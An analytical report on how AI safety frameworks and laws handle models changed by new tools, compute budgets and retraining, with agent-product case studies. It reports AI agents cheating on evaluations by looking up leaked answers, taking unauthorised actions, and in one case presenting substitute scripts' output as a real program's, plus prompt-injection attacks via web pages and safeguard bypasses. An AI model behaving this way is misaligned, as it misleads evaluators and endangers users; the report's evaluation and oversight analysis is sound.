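According to METR, xAI's and NVIDIA's frameworks did not specify when or how often to test. Neither therefore set a fixed interval or a deadline for reassessing a changed model. This is harder to excuse at xAI, which relies on benchmarks. These are among the easiest tests to repeat, so xAI could run them on every update.

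Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did have rules on when to test. However, METR's category for such rules includes testing during training and before release, so a company can have one without promising to retest a model already on sale. The three companies' commitments to full elicitation may do more for later changes, because a first test with good tools also covers some later products. That first result matters a lot at Amazon because the development team applies safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a changed model that nobody evaluates would not trigger them.

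Some of these ratings can go out of date without any gain in capability. Microsoft rates a model low for weapons risk if it either does not respond to questions about attacks with such weapons or responds with information that is already public. A model could therefore get a low rating just by refusing, and the rating would no longer hold if a customer's fine-tuning removed the refusals, even if it added no new knowledge. NVIDIA's categories depend partly on autonomy, so turning a chatbot into an agent could move it to a higher category without changing its weights.

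SB 53 now requires any of the five companies that has trained a model above the compute threshold and has enough revenue to publish its own test for a substantial modification. If a company's 2025 framework didn't address changed models, that test may be its first public statement of which changes it considers substantial.

### One browser under six sets of rules

In April, Larch's company gives the model a browser but does no new training. In the company's March tests, which were run without web access, Larch scored 40, below the threshold of 50. With the browser, it would score 52. This example assumes that Larch counts as a frontier model in California and New York and that the company has signed the EU code.

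| Rules | What the browser requires |
|---|---|
| EU code | A full assessment and an updated Model Report, both before launch |
| SB 53 | A public report by the launch date, if the company's own test counts added tools |
| RAISE Act | The same, for launches from January 2027 |
| Microsoft's framework | A higher rating if Larch now gives real help with a weapon, but not if it only passes on public information |
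| Meta's framework | A higher rating only if Larch with a browser would uniquely enable an attack |
| NVIDIA's framework | A new risk category if the browser makes Larch autonomous enough, but no set time for deciding |

The answer is clearest under the EU code. The tool is new, the company added it deliberately, and a score of 52 removes the reason for accepting the risk, so the company cannot launch until it has added protections and found the remaining risk acceptable. If Larch had scored 41 with the browser, that reason would probably still have held, and the company could have waited for its next six-monthly update. But the company would have to run a test to find out the score, and the code guarantees such a test only if the company made new tools one of its trigger points.

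Under SB 53, whether a change requires a new report depends on how the company's own framework defines a substantial modification. If the company defined it as further training above a certain amount of compute, adding a browser requires no report. If it wrote "any change that materially increases a catastrophic risk", a rise from 40 to 52 in biology probably does require one. The law's text gives some support to both readings. It defines a frontier model by how much training it took, which suggests that only training can modify it. But it also defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", and adding a browser plainly changes the system.

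SB 53 excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form without a foundation model, so the company might also argue that a browser cannot add catastrophic risk because it only retrieves what is already online. The exclusion would cover a protocol that Larch copies from a web page, but not Larch reading six papers and working out why a particular virus culture keeps dying. The laboratory questions test that second kind of help.

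Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks also consider what a model adds to what is already available. Microsoft's lowest rating allows for public information, so a test has to separate what Larch retrieves from what it works out. Meta asks whether the AI would uniquely enable the attack, so the rating depends on how Larch compares with other tools. If an attacker could do as well with an ordinary search engine, the rating stays the same regardless of Larch's score.

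The three frameworks discussed earlier also differ on the browser. OpenAI's would probably require tests, Google's might not trigger a check because there was no training run, and Anthropic could wait for its next Risk Report.

The answers change again if a customer adds the browser. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. SB 53 defines the term the same way, so the customer does not have to produce a report under either law. Larch's company does not seem to have to produce one either, since it has not deployed a modified model. Under the EU code, Larch's company would have to update its Model Report once it learned that the customer's browser had undermined its justification.

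## Measuring what browsing, tools and computing time add

Most of the rules on new tools depend on measuring what the tool adds. The basic method is to test the same weights twice, once with the tool and once without, keeping everything else the same.

A web browser complicates this measurement because the answers to the test may be online. Many old hacking exercises have published solutions, so a model can succeed by copying one instead of solving the exercise itself. Testers have to find the runs in which a model did this and work out how much they raised the score.

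### An early measurement

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contains an early published comparison of this kind. Deep Research, launched that February, is an agent that browses the web in many steps and writes a report. OpenAI tested it on more than 100 public capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran each exercise 16 times and checked that all of them could be solved without browsing, because any that required a browser could have exaggerated the effect of browsing.

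| Level | Solved within 12 attempts, no browsing | Solved within 12 attempts, browsing | Single attempts, browsing, all runs | Single attempts, browsing, runs with hints or solutions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The 12-attempt measure, called pass@12, counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. It suits cases where an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. A model with a 20% chance of solving each exercise on any given attempt would have a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@12 of 93%.

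Pass@12 also magnifies the effect of leaked solutions. A model with a 10% chance of finding the solution online in any one attempt has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 12 attempts. This may help explain the jump from 55% to 91% at college level.

After OpenAI removed the runs affected by leaks, some exercises had fewer than 12 left, so it used pass@1 for this analysis. Scores from the remaining runs were within the margin of error of those without browsing. OpenAI concluded that most of the gain came from contamination, meaning the model had found hints or answers, and that browsing might not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking.

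That is probably right, but removing runs is a crude correction because a model may be most likely to look for a solution when it is stuck. Suppose 30 runs out of 100 find a solution online and would otherwise have succeeded 10% of the time, while the other 70 succeed 50% of the time. Removing the 30 runs gives a score of 50%, but the score without any leaks would have been 38%. Removing runs can also make the score too low, if the model would have solved many of the removed exercises by itself.

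Even with the contaminated runs included, the model's scores were below OpenAI's threshold for High risk in cybersecurity, so OpenAI could classify the model without calculating exactly how much the leaks had inflated them. Other companies can also skip this calculation when an inflated score is still below the threshold.

### Where browsing helped

OpenAI also tested Deep Research on 350 unpublished questions about virology troubleshooting. Browsing improved the score because the model found useful information, and leaks could not explain the gain because the answers were not online. A version without the final safety training scored 62% with browsing, 21 points more than the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than browsing, so this gap does not show how much browsing added.

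On another laboratory troubleshooting test, with 108 questions adapted from a published set, the released model scored 28% with browsing and 27% without. The value of browsing can therefore vary even between tests of similar skills, so a company that finds no effect on hacking has learned very little about the effect on biology.

### Leaked answers in later tests

Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On one public set of hacking exercises, they found that at least 0.3% of runs had succeeded by looking up the answer. That share is far lower than in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI had trained Deep Research to browse.

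According to CAISI, the only models that succeeded by finding leaked answers online were o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newer and more capable models it tested. They searched with their command-line and Python tools, so a test "without browsing" is offline only if the testers also cut those tools off from the internet. Because stronger models seem better at finding leaked answers, a company comparing two versions of a model could mistake better searching for better hacking.

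The number of leaked answers an agent finds online doesn't show how much they raise its score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could already answer most of the questions without the leaks. In their main experiments, on a different agent, they estimated that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

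*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which evaluators supply the correct answer in some runs and a matched wrong answer in others. If only the correct answer raises the score, the agent is probably copying. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, still listed searching for solutions as a common form of cheating.

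### What the scores leave out

Adding a browser can make a product more dangerous without improving any test score. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, or in an image on it, and a model that follows them might reveal a password from the user's conversation. The model can also compile a profile of a private person from scattered facts.

OpenAI tested for both with separate evaluations. Instructions planted in text succeeded in roughly 2% to 4% of trials before OpenAI added protections, and in almost none afterwards. OpenAI also stopped the model from opening arbitrary web addresses, because the model could have leaked a secret by including it in an address. A company that repeated only its hacking and biology tests would not have known whether these protections worked.

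Logged-in accounts, payment cards and the power to act also need their own tests. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reported that 10 of 122 runs in AISI tests with open internet access included unauthorised actions.

The comparison also leaves out the person using the model, who already has a browser. A patient user could paste web pages into Larch before the company launched browsing, so the launch might save time more than it adds new ability. Human trials can measure what a model adds to ordinary search. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes one in which the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for a group with only the internet. That is good evidence that models help people who already have search, but it does not show how much more a model can do once it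 has a search tool.

### Larger computing budgets

A company can also make a model more capable just by letting it work longer. Testers usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limits on their private hacking tasks, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported the results in March 2026. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

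The effect is much weaker on some other kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in the same scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in only five of those attempts was it told after each submission whether its answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
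|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The low software figures depend on the starting budget, because the two software benchmarks' usual budgets can already be large enough to capture most of the available gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reported a gain of about 25% on those benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

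Feedback seems to explain part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. AISI also suggests that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacking attempt gives quick feedback, while a laboratory experiment can take days. More computing time might therefore raise Larch's hacking score more than its biology score, though none of these studies measured dangerous biological skills.

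The token budget matters most for long tasks, because models run out of tokens on those first. AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled human about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, and AISI's estimate of the rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher with the larger budget. A company that tests an old and a new version with the same small budget may therefore miss much of the improvement.

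### How much scaffolds matter

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared the best outside scaffolds with a minimal one on a benchmark of software repairs. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

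METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is good evidence that a commercial scaffold does not always help. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products their developers had built for them. Neither model did significantly better than in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case the original limit had lowered its score, but the result barely changed.

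In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on a test of general research tasks and found large differences in scores. The results contradicted a prediction, published beforehand, that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by about 6. The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures cuts it to 14. One scaffold also had a different set of web tools, which may explain some of the differences.

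In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models and found that, at a given price, the scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the model did. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes their effect hard to isolate. But they also found that the same scaffold can help one model and hold back another, so a company cannot assume that a scaffold that added three points to last year's model will add three to this year's.

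### Designing a before-and-after test

Suppose Larch's company wants to add a browser and also let the model work ten times as long. It should test the changes together as well as separately. The results might look like this:

| | Normal budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| No browser | 40 | 42 |
| Browser | 43 | 52 |

When tested separately, the browser adds three points and the larger token budget adds two, which would give the new product a score of 45. With both, it scores 52, above the threshold of 50, because reading web pages uses up tokens and the normal budget runs out before the model can make full use of the browser.

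The company should use a version of Larch that rarely refuses. On one set of OpenAI's biology questions, the released Deep Research model scored 0% on the physical steps because it refused to answer, so a comparison using that version could have found no effect from any tool. Testers also need to put equal effort into the runs with and without a tool. For one version of Deep Research, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools to improve hacking scores without browsing but not with it, so comparing the two scores would understate what the browser added.

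To address leaks, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends clear rules for the model, limits on internet access, and AI tools that search the records for cheating, with people checking what they find. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and restricts its hacking tests to software downloads and approved websites. Strict limits can also block legitimate research, so it makes sense to test Larch both with the open web and with approved sites only. If it scores 52 with the open web and 47 with approved sites, the company needs new, unpublished questions to find out which score is more accurate. If it scores 48 with the open web, it is below the threshold even if leaks raised its score.

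The company also has to allow for chance. If the browser lets Larch answer 16 questions it had missed, but Larch now misses 4 it had got right, the net gain is 12 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If Larch had gained 8 questions and lost 5, the net gain would be 3 points with a standard error of about 3.6. A true gain of 10 points, enough to reach the threshold, would still be plausible, so the company could not conclude that the browser had no effect.

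The company should record the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and its rule for handling leaks, and publish them with the scores. CAISI had been running one coding benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

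## Agent products: Operator, Deep Research, ChatGPT agent and after

OpenAI retrained a model for each of its first agent products and also gave it new tools. Outsiders cannot fully separate the two effects, which makes before-and-after tests harder to interpret than if only the tools had changed. The launches are still among the best-documented cases of a developer deciding how to rate an agent made from an existing model.

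| Launch in 2025 | Built on | New training | OpenAI's rating | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 23 January | GPT-4o | Using screens, buttons and menus | Medium for persuasion, otherwise Low | At launch |
| Deep Research, early February | An early version of o3, not yet released | Browsing and analysing data | Medium in all four fields | 25 February |
| Operator on o3, 23 May | o3 | "Minimal", including safety data | Below High in all three fields | Same day |
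| ChatGPT agent, 17 July | The o3 family | A new model for agent tasks | High for biology and chemistry, otherwise below High | Same day |

The first two ratings come from the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which included persuasion as a risk category and had Low and Medium levels. The other two come from the April 2025 version, which dropped persuasion and both levels.

### Two versions of Operator

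Operator used a web browser on the user's behalf, for example to book a restaurant or order food. Information Age reported that OpenAI released it as a research preview on 23 January 2025. InfoQ (2025) explained that Operator's model interpreted the screen using GPT-4o's ability to read images, and that OpenAI had trained the model further to work with buttons and menus. Users had to enter passwords themselves, and Operator refused some risky tasks such as bank transactions.

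According to Sherwood News, people with expertise in social engineering, weapons and cybersecurity tested the model before release, and OpenAI rated it Low for everything except persuasion. These ratings did not cover the risk, introduced by the browser, that a malicious web page could take control of the agent. In OpenAI's test, the model followed planted instructions 23% of the time without the separate monitor that was the main defense.

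In May OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3 and kept the product's name. Developers who used Operator's model through OpenAI's API still got the older one. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the new version inherited o3's ratings, which were below High in all three fields, because the extra training was minimal and the product had no direct access to a terminal or coding environment. OpenAI also reran its biology tests and found that the new Operator did worse than o3.

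This is a reasonable way to reuse an assessment, because the older rating should cover a product that can do less than the model it came from, and OpenAI checked the field where a mistake would be most serious. But OpenAI did not say whether it tested a version of Operator that rarely refuses, so refusals could explain part of the lower score.

OpenAI retested the safeguards on the new model. It asked for confirmation before 94% of the actions that needed it, up from 92% for the old model, and planted instructions misled it 20% of the time, down from 23%.

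### Deep Research's late system card

OpenAI released Deep Research to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, two days after publishing the system card for a smaller model, o3-mini. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to search, click, scroll, read files and analyse data by running code. The full o3 was not yet on sale, and at launch OpenAI had published no assessment of either the underlying model or the product.

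In *We're in Deep Research*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had released neither a system card nor any account of testing by outside experts. He thought this went against the spirit of AI companies' public commitments, made in Washington and Seoul, to report on significant new models. He also noted that OpenAI seemed not to have used Deep Research when testing o3-mini, although Deep Research must have been nearly finished by then. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, found OpenAI's announcement too vague to show what testing the company had done. It promised "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks, and Brundage asked whether that meant OpenAI had so far run automated tests but no expert testing.

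OpenAI replied in a formal statement that it had tested the early version of o3 before launch, rated it Medium, and run further tests on the risks of browsing. It promised to publish a system card when the product reached subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Mowshowitz learned that OpenAI believed that, in general, it had to test a model before even a limited release, but had to publish a system card only when the model reached Plus users, free users or developers.

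OpenAI kept to this. It published the card on 25 February, the day Plus users, who pay $20 a month, got access (Willison, 2025). The card contained the Medium rating that OpenAI had already announced, which is some evidence that the main assessment came before the launch. OpenAI also wrote that it had done further manual and automated testing before widening access. The main results are undated, so a reader can't tell which of them OpenAI had at launch.

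The critics were therefore probably wrong if they suspected that OpenAI had skipped its tests, but they were right that nobody outside the company could check for about three weeks. OpenAI also drew a poor line between Pro and Plus. The $200 price keeps out casual users but not someone serious about causing harm, and Pro users could request 100 research reports a month. Mowshowitz made the same objection, though he had some sympathy with the view that a slow product with limited use was mostly harmless.

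The contents of the card made the delay matter more. Deep Research was the first model that OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. Even without browsing, it solved nearly three times as many college-level hacking exercises as o1, an earlier model, so most of that gain came from the new model rather than the browser. Anyone who had thought of the product as an existing model with a search tool would have underestimated it. Deep Research was rated Medium in every field, the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model under the rules at the time. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

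### ChatGPT agent's precautionary rating

Five months later, OpenAI could no longer rule this out for ChatGPT agent, which combined Deep Research's ability to work through many sources with Operator's visual browser. The agent could also run code in a terminal and connect to accounts such as Google Drive. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid…*, reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

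The test results explain the hesitation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent with o3 on many tests, and the two models did about equally well on most of them.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models compared, but below the median expert's 42% |
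| 15 virology questions that o3 usually fails | Failed them too |
| 10 biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Hacking exercises, without browsing | About the same as o3 |
| Software and AI research tasks | No improvement |

The lead on laboratory protocols is less certain than it appears, because OpenAI earlier published a score of 43% for o3 with browsing, which would have put o3 ahead. OpenAI lowered the score after removing more of the runs or questions affected by leaked answers.

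The clearest gain was on the literature questions, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose because o3 usually got them wrong. If o3 had the same 15% chance on each of the ten questions, it would get four or more right about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level except on tasks that benefit from finding and analysing several sources. It thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be especially useful to a malicious user. In one exercise on obtaining a pathogen, the agent got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.

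During two of SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores then fell below o3's. SecureBio was working through the ChatGPT website and could not control the change, a problem that can affect anyone who tests a live product. Those two results are weak evidence of what the model could do at full effort.

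Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused. They thought it answered knowledge questions almost as well as a specialist and could do days of research in minutes. It was weaker at tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults. It also made mistakes that could set someone with a little experience back by months.

OpenAI then gave quizzes on making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, to people with no background in biology. On abrin, those with the agent averaged 50.5% and those with only a search engine and similar resources averaged 44.7%. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. The study makes a large benefit unlikely, but it was too small to determine whether there was a modest one. Participants used a version with safeguards, so the study does not measure how much the same model would help novices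 without them.

### New tools, new training or caution

New tools can explain part of the decision. The agent did better than o3 mainly on tasks where a long search helps, and a better browser and a terminal should make such searches easier. But o3 could already browse, and the new tools did not help on every task. When SecureBio asked the agent to use a protein design program, the agent failed to install it, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

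New training could have produced the same pattern, because a model that has learned to search persistently will also do better on literature questions. A table like the one for Larch, showing results with and without the browser and with and without a larger budget, would help here. OpenAI could have run o3 with all the agent's tools and the agent's model with none. It compared several results with and without browsing, but the card does not appear to contain the full comparison.

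OpenAI attributed the new rating to accumulated progress. It wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold. A company that asked only whether ChatGPT agent was much more capable than o3 would have answered no and left the rating unchanged.

But OpenAI had used almost the same words about Deep Research in February and had rated it Medium, so caution must have played a part too. The decision had also become easier, because the April 2025 framework had dropped the ban on releasing a model still rated High after safeguards, and by July OpenAI had spent more than a year building safeguards for biology. OpenAI could now release a product rated High, using protections that were largely ready.

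The best explanation seems to be a combination of accumulated progress and caution, with the gain in searching as the last small step. Suppose three successive versions of Larch score 46, 48 and 49 on its biology test, where the threshold is 50 and each score has a standard error of 3 points. Going by the scores alone, the chance that each version's true ability has reached the threshold is about 9%, 25% and 37%. If the company decides to act once the chance exceeds a third, it will add safeguards to the third version but not the second, even though their scores differ by one point.

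Outside reaction was mostly favorable. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence, but asked how well the protections would hold up against determined users. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* judged the test results mixed and credited the UK's AISI with making the product safer. AISI had found seven attacks that bypassed the safeguards on a wide range of questions, and OpenAI fixed them all.

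### What the rating implied for o3

When OpenAI announced the High rating, o3 had been on sale since April with a rating below High. It had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. If two models do about equally well on most biology tests, and the company cannot rule out that one is dangerous, it needs a good reason to rule out that the other is. o3 is in the same position as the version that scored 48 in the Larch example.

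OpenAI's best reason for rating the agent and o3 differently was that the agent could carry a long search through to a usable answer, which o3 could not. That would justify different ratings for two finished products. It is a weaker defense of o3's rating as a model, because developers with paid access to o3 could build their own scaffold with a browser and a terminal, and might have gained some of that ability.

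Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also made a broader claim than the rating, about current models in general, which included o3. Nolan quotes him as saying that it might have been true in 2024 that models offered only what a search engine could find, but that it was "definitely not true today".

OpenAI's framework did not require a new assessment of o3 in response to this doubt, because its rule applies to new or updated deployments and o3 was neither. OpenAI could have reopened o3's rating voluntarily, but the agent's card mentions no plan to do so. The card still described o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, as "not a High capability model in biology".

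The protections differed in practice. On a set of hard prompts written by people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, with training as the only safeguard, the agent gave unsafe answers 12% of the time and o4-mini 22%. The agent also had a second layer covering all its traffic, in which one model picked out conversations about biology and another checked them for dangerous content. AISI had first tried its attacks on the older o3 with an earlier version of the protections, but the card does not show how well o3's safeguards worked by July.

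The mismatch did not last long for OpenAI's main reasoning model. In August, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High for biology and chemistry on the same precautionary basis. From then on, its main reasoning model had the rating whether or not a product used it as an agent.

### Agents closer to a pure wrapper

A pure wrapper is an agent product that puts new software around a model without changing its weights. Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, is the closest OpenAI came to one in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (October 2025) described Atlas's agent mode as ChatGPT agent working inside the user's own browser. OpenAI also mentioned improvements that made the agent faster and more useful, so it may have done some retraining. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas.

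OpenAI gave Atlas no risk rating in the announcement and referred readers to the ChatGPT agent card from July. This was sensible for biology because the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files or access other programs on the computer. It had fewer means of doing technical work than ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had already treated as High, so the old rating probably erred on the side of caution.

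The July card was much less useful on the risk of hijacking. ChatGPT agent worked on a remote computer, and OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT's memory to stop malicious pages from extracting data from it. In Atlas, the agent had access to browsing history and could act on sites where the user was already logged in. OpenAI added limits, including a pause on sensitive sites such as banks and an option to run the agent logged out, but did not publish new test results with them.

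In the July tests, the model resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for Operator on o3. These figures leave out the monitors and filters around the model, which may have stopped many of the remaining attacks. But each successful attack could do more harm to a user of Atlas, and repeating the biology tests would not have revealed that.

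For three releases of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI further trained an existing model rather than building a wrapper around it, and published a separate report on each. *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) described the original Codex model, a version of o3 with further reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In September, *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covered a retrained GPT-5. In December, *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) covered a retrained GPT-5.2, which OpenAI described as significantly stronger in cybersecurity.

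Codex first ran in a sealed environment with no network access. OpenAI later let users turn on network access, for example so that the agent could install missing software, and this change required no training. OpenAI explained that the original restriction had reduced risks such as planted instructions while it gathered feedback, and that users wanted to choose for themselves. The change gave the agent a new tool and also made a safeguard optional. A report that relied on the absence of network access would no longer apply to users who turned it on, even though the model was the same.

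Anthropic mostly rates the model, and products built on it take the model's rating. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it also released new ways to use Claude in Chrome, in Excel and on the desktop, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Windows Report's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 with major upgrades in coding and reasoning* noted that the Chrome product became available to Max subscribers at the same time. Opus 4.5 stayed at ASL-3, the set of protections that Anthropic already applied to its strongest models, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called "a non-trivial decision". Because that level applied to the model, Claude in Chrome did not need a separate level. Cowork, Anthropic's later agent for office tasks, presumably gets its protections the same way, since Anthropic was still setting safeguards against biological and chemical misuse model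 by model when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5.

This can work well if the model's assessment includes the products. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for safety as an agent and published the results in the model's system card. *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, a press report, described two of the coding results. Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one test but did worse in another test inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tests used different requests, so the product may not have caused the difference. Still, a company that ran only the first test would have overestimated the product's safety.

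*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for 30 widely used agents and found a system card specific to the agent for only four: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a browser by reading the screen. In one passage it counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code, perhaps because it is hard to say when an addendum or a chapter in a model's card is specific enough. For 25 of the 30 agents, it found no published results from internal safety tests.

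Many of these agents are wrappers, meaning that their makers rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and add their own software. Perplexity's Comet browser could carry out tasks with very little supervision, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it. The company that assessed the model has usually not tested the finished agent, and the agent's maker may be unable to test the model with its safeguards removed.

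A product's model can also change after its system card is written. By the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry listed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 among the available models, but it linked to a system card for the product as OpenAI had launched it, with a model from the o3 family. To find the rating that applied, a user would have had to work out which model was running and then look up that model's card.

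OpenAI has continued to organise its reports mainly by model. In autumn 2026, the eight most recent entries on its *Deployment safety* page included reports on several GPT-6 models, an image generator and a voice model, but none had an agent product's name in its title. OpenAI may still have been testing agents, since a model's card can include such tests, as the one for Opus 4.5 did.

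## Updates to a model after release

Unless Larch's company announces the August retraining, customers can only guess from the answers that something has changed.

### What a model name covers

A company can keep a model's name while changing its weights, rewriting the system prompt, sending requests to a different model, adjusting the safeguards, or altering the software and chips that run the model.

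One name can cover several models. OpenAI described gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and sold both, along with smaller versions, as GPT-5. A company can also change which model answers. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* that OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free ChatGPT users who had reached their GPT-4o limit, which moved those users to a new model without their choosing it.

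The software that serves a model can accidentally change its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Developers who use a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, can often choose a dated version. If Larch's company offers both "larch-march" and "larch-latest", the first should keep using the March weights, while the second switches to the new weights in August. Chatbot users usually get the current version.

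The company serving a model can send requests for a dated name to a different model. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a model with twice as many weights. It recorded the change in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that requests for V4 Pro would go to the cheaper V4.1 Flash from the 14th, about four days after Flash came out (The AI Downside, *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash*, 2026). Flash was better on all of DeepSeek's own tests, according to the company. That is good news for most customers, but an assessment of V4 Pro does not cover the model now served under its name.

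Letting customers stay on an older version also has a safety drawback. If the August retraining blocks a way around Larch's refusals, customers who stay on the March version do not get that protection. The company is then selling two versions, and its assessment has to cover both.

### Small gains and the choice of baseline

Suppose Larch starts with a biology score of 40, and the threshold for concern is still 50. The company retrains Larch five times, and each update adds 3 points to the score. The company's policy requires a reassessment after a gain of 5 points or more.

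| Update | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6, so reassess |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 6, so reassess |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 3 |

If the company compares each update with the previous release, it never reassesses Larch and ends up selling a model 5 points above the threshold. If it compares with the last assessed version, it has to reassess at the second update and again at the fourth, when it finds that Larch has crossed the threshold.

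Comparing each update with the last assessed version also copes better with measurement error. Suppose each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. At the second update, the true gain since the last assessment is 6 points, but there is about a 31% chance that the company will measure less than 5 and miss it. By the third update, the true gain is 9 points, and the chance of measuring less than 5 is only about 2%. A company that compares each update with the previous release doesn't get this second chance, because each comparison leaves out the gains from earlier updates.

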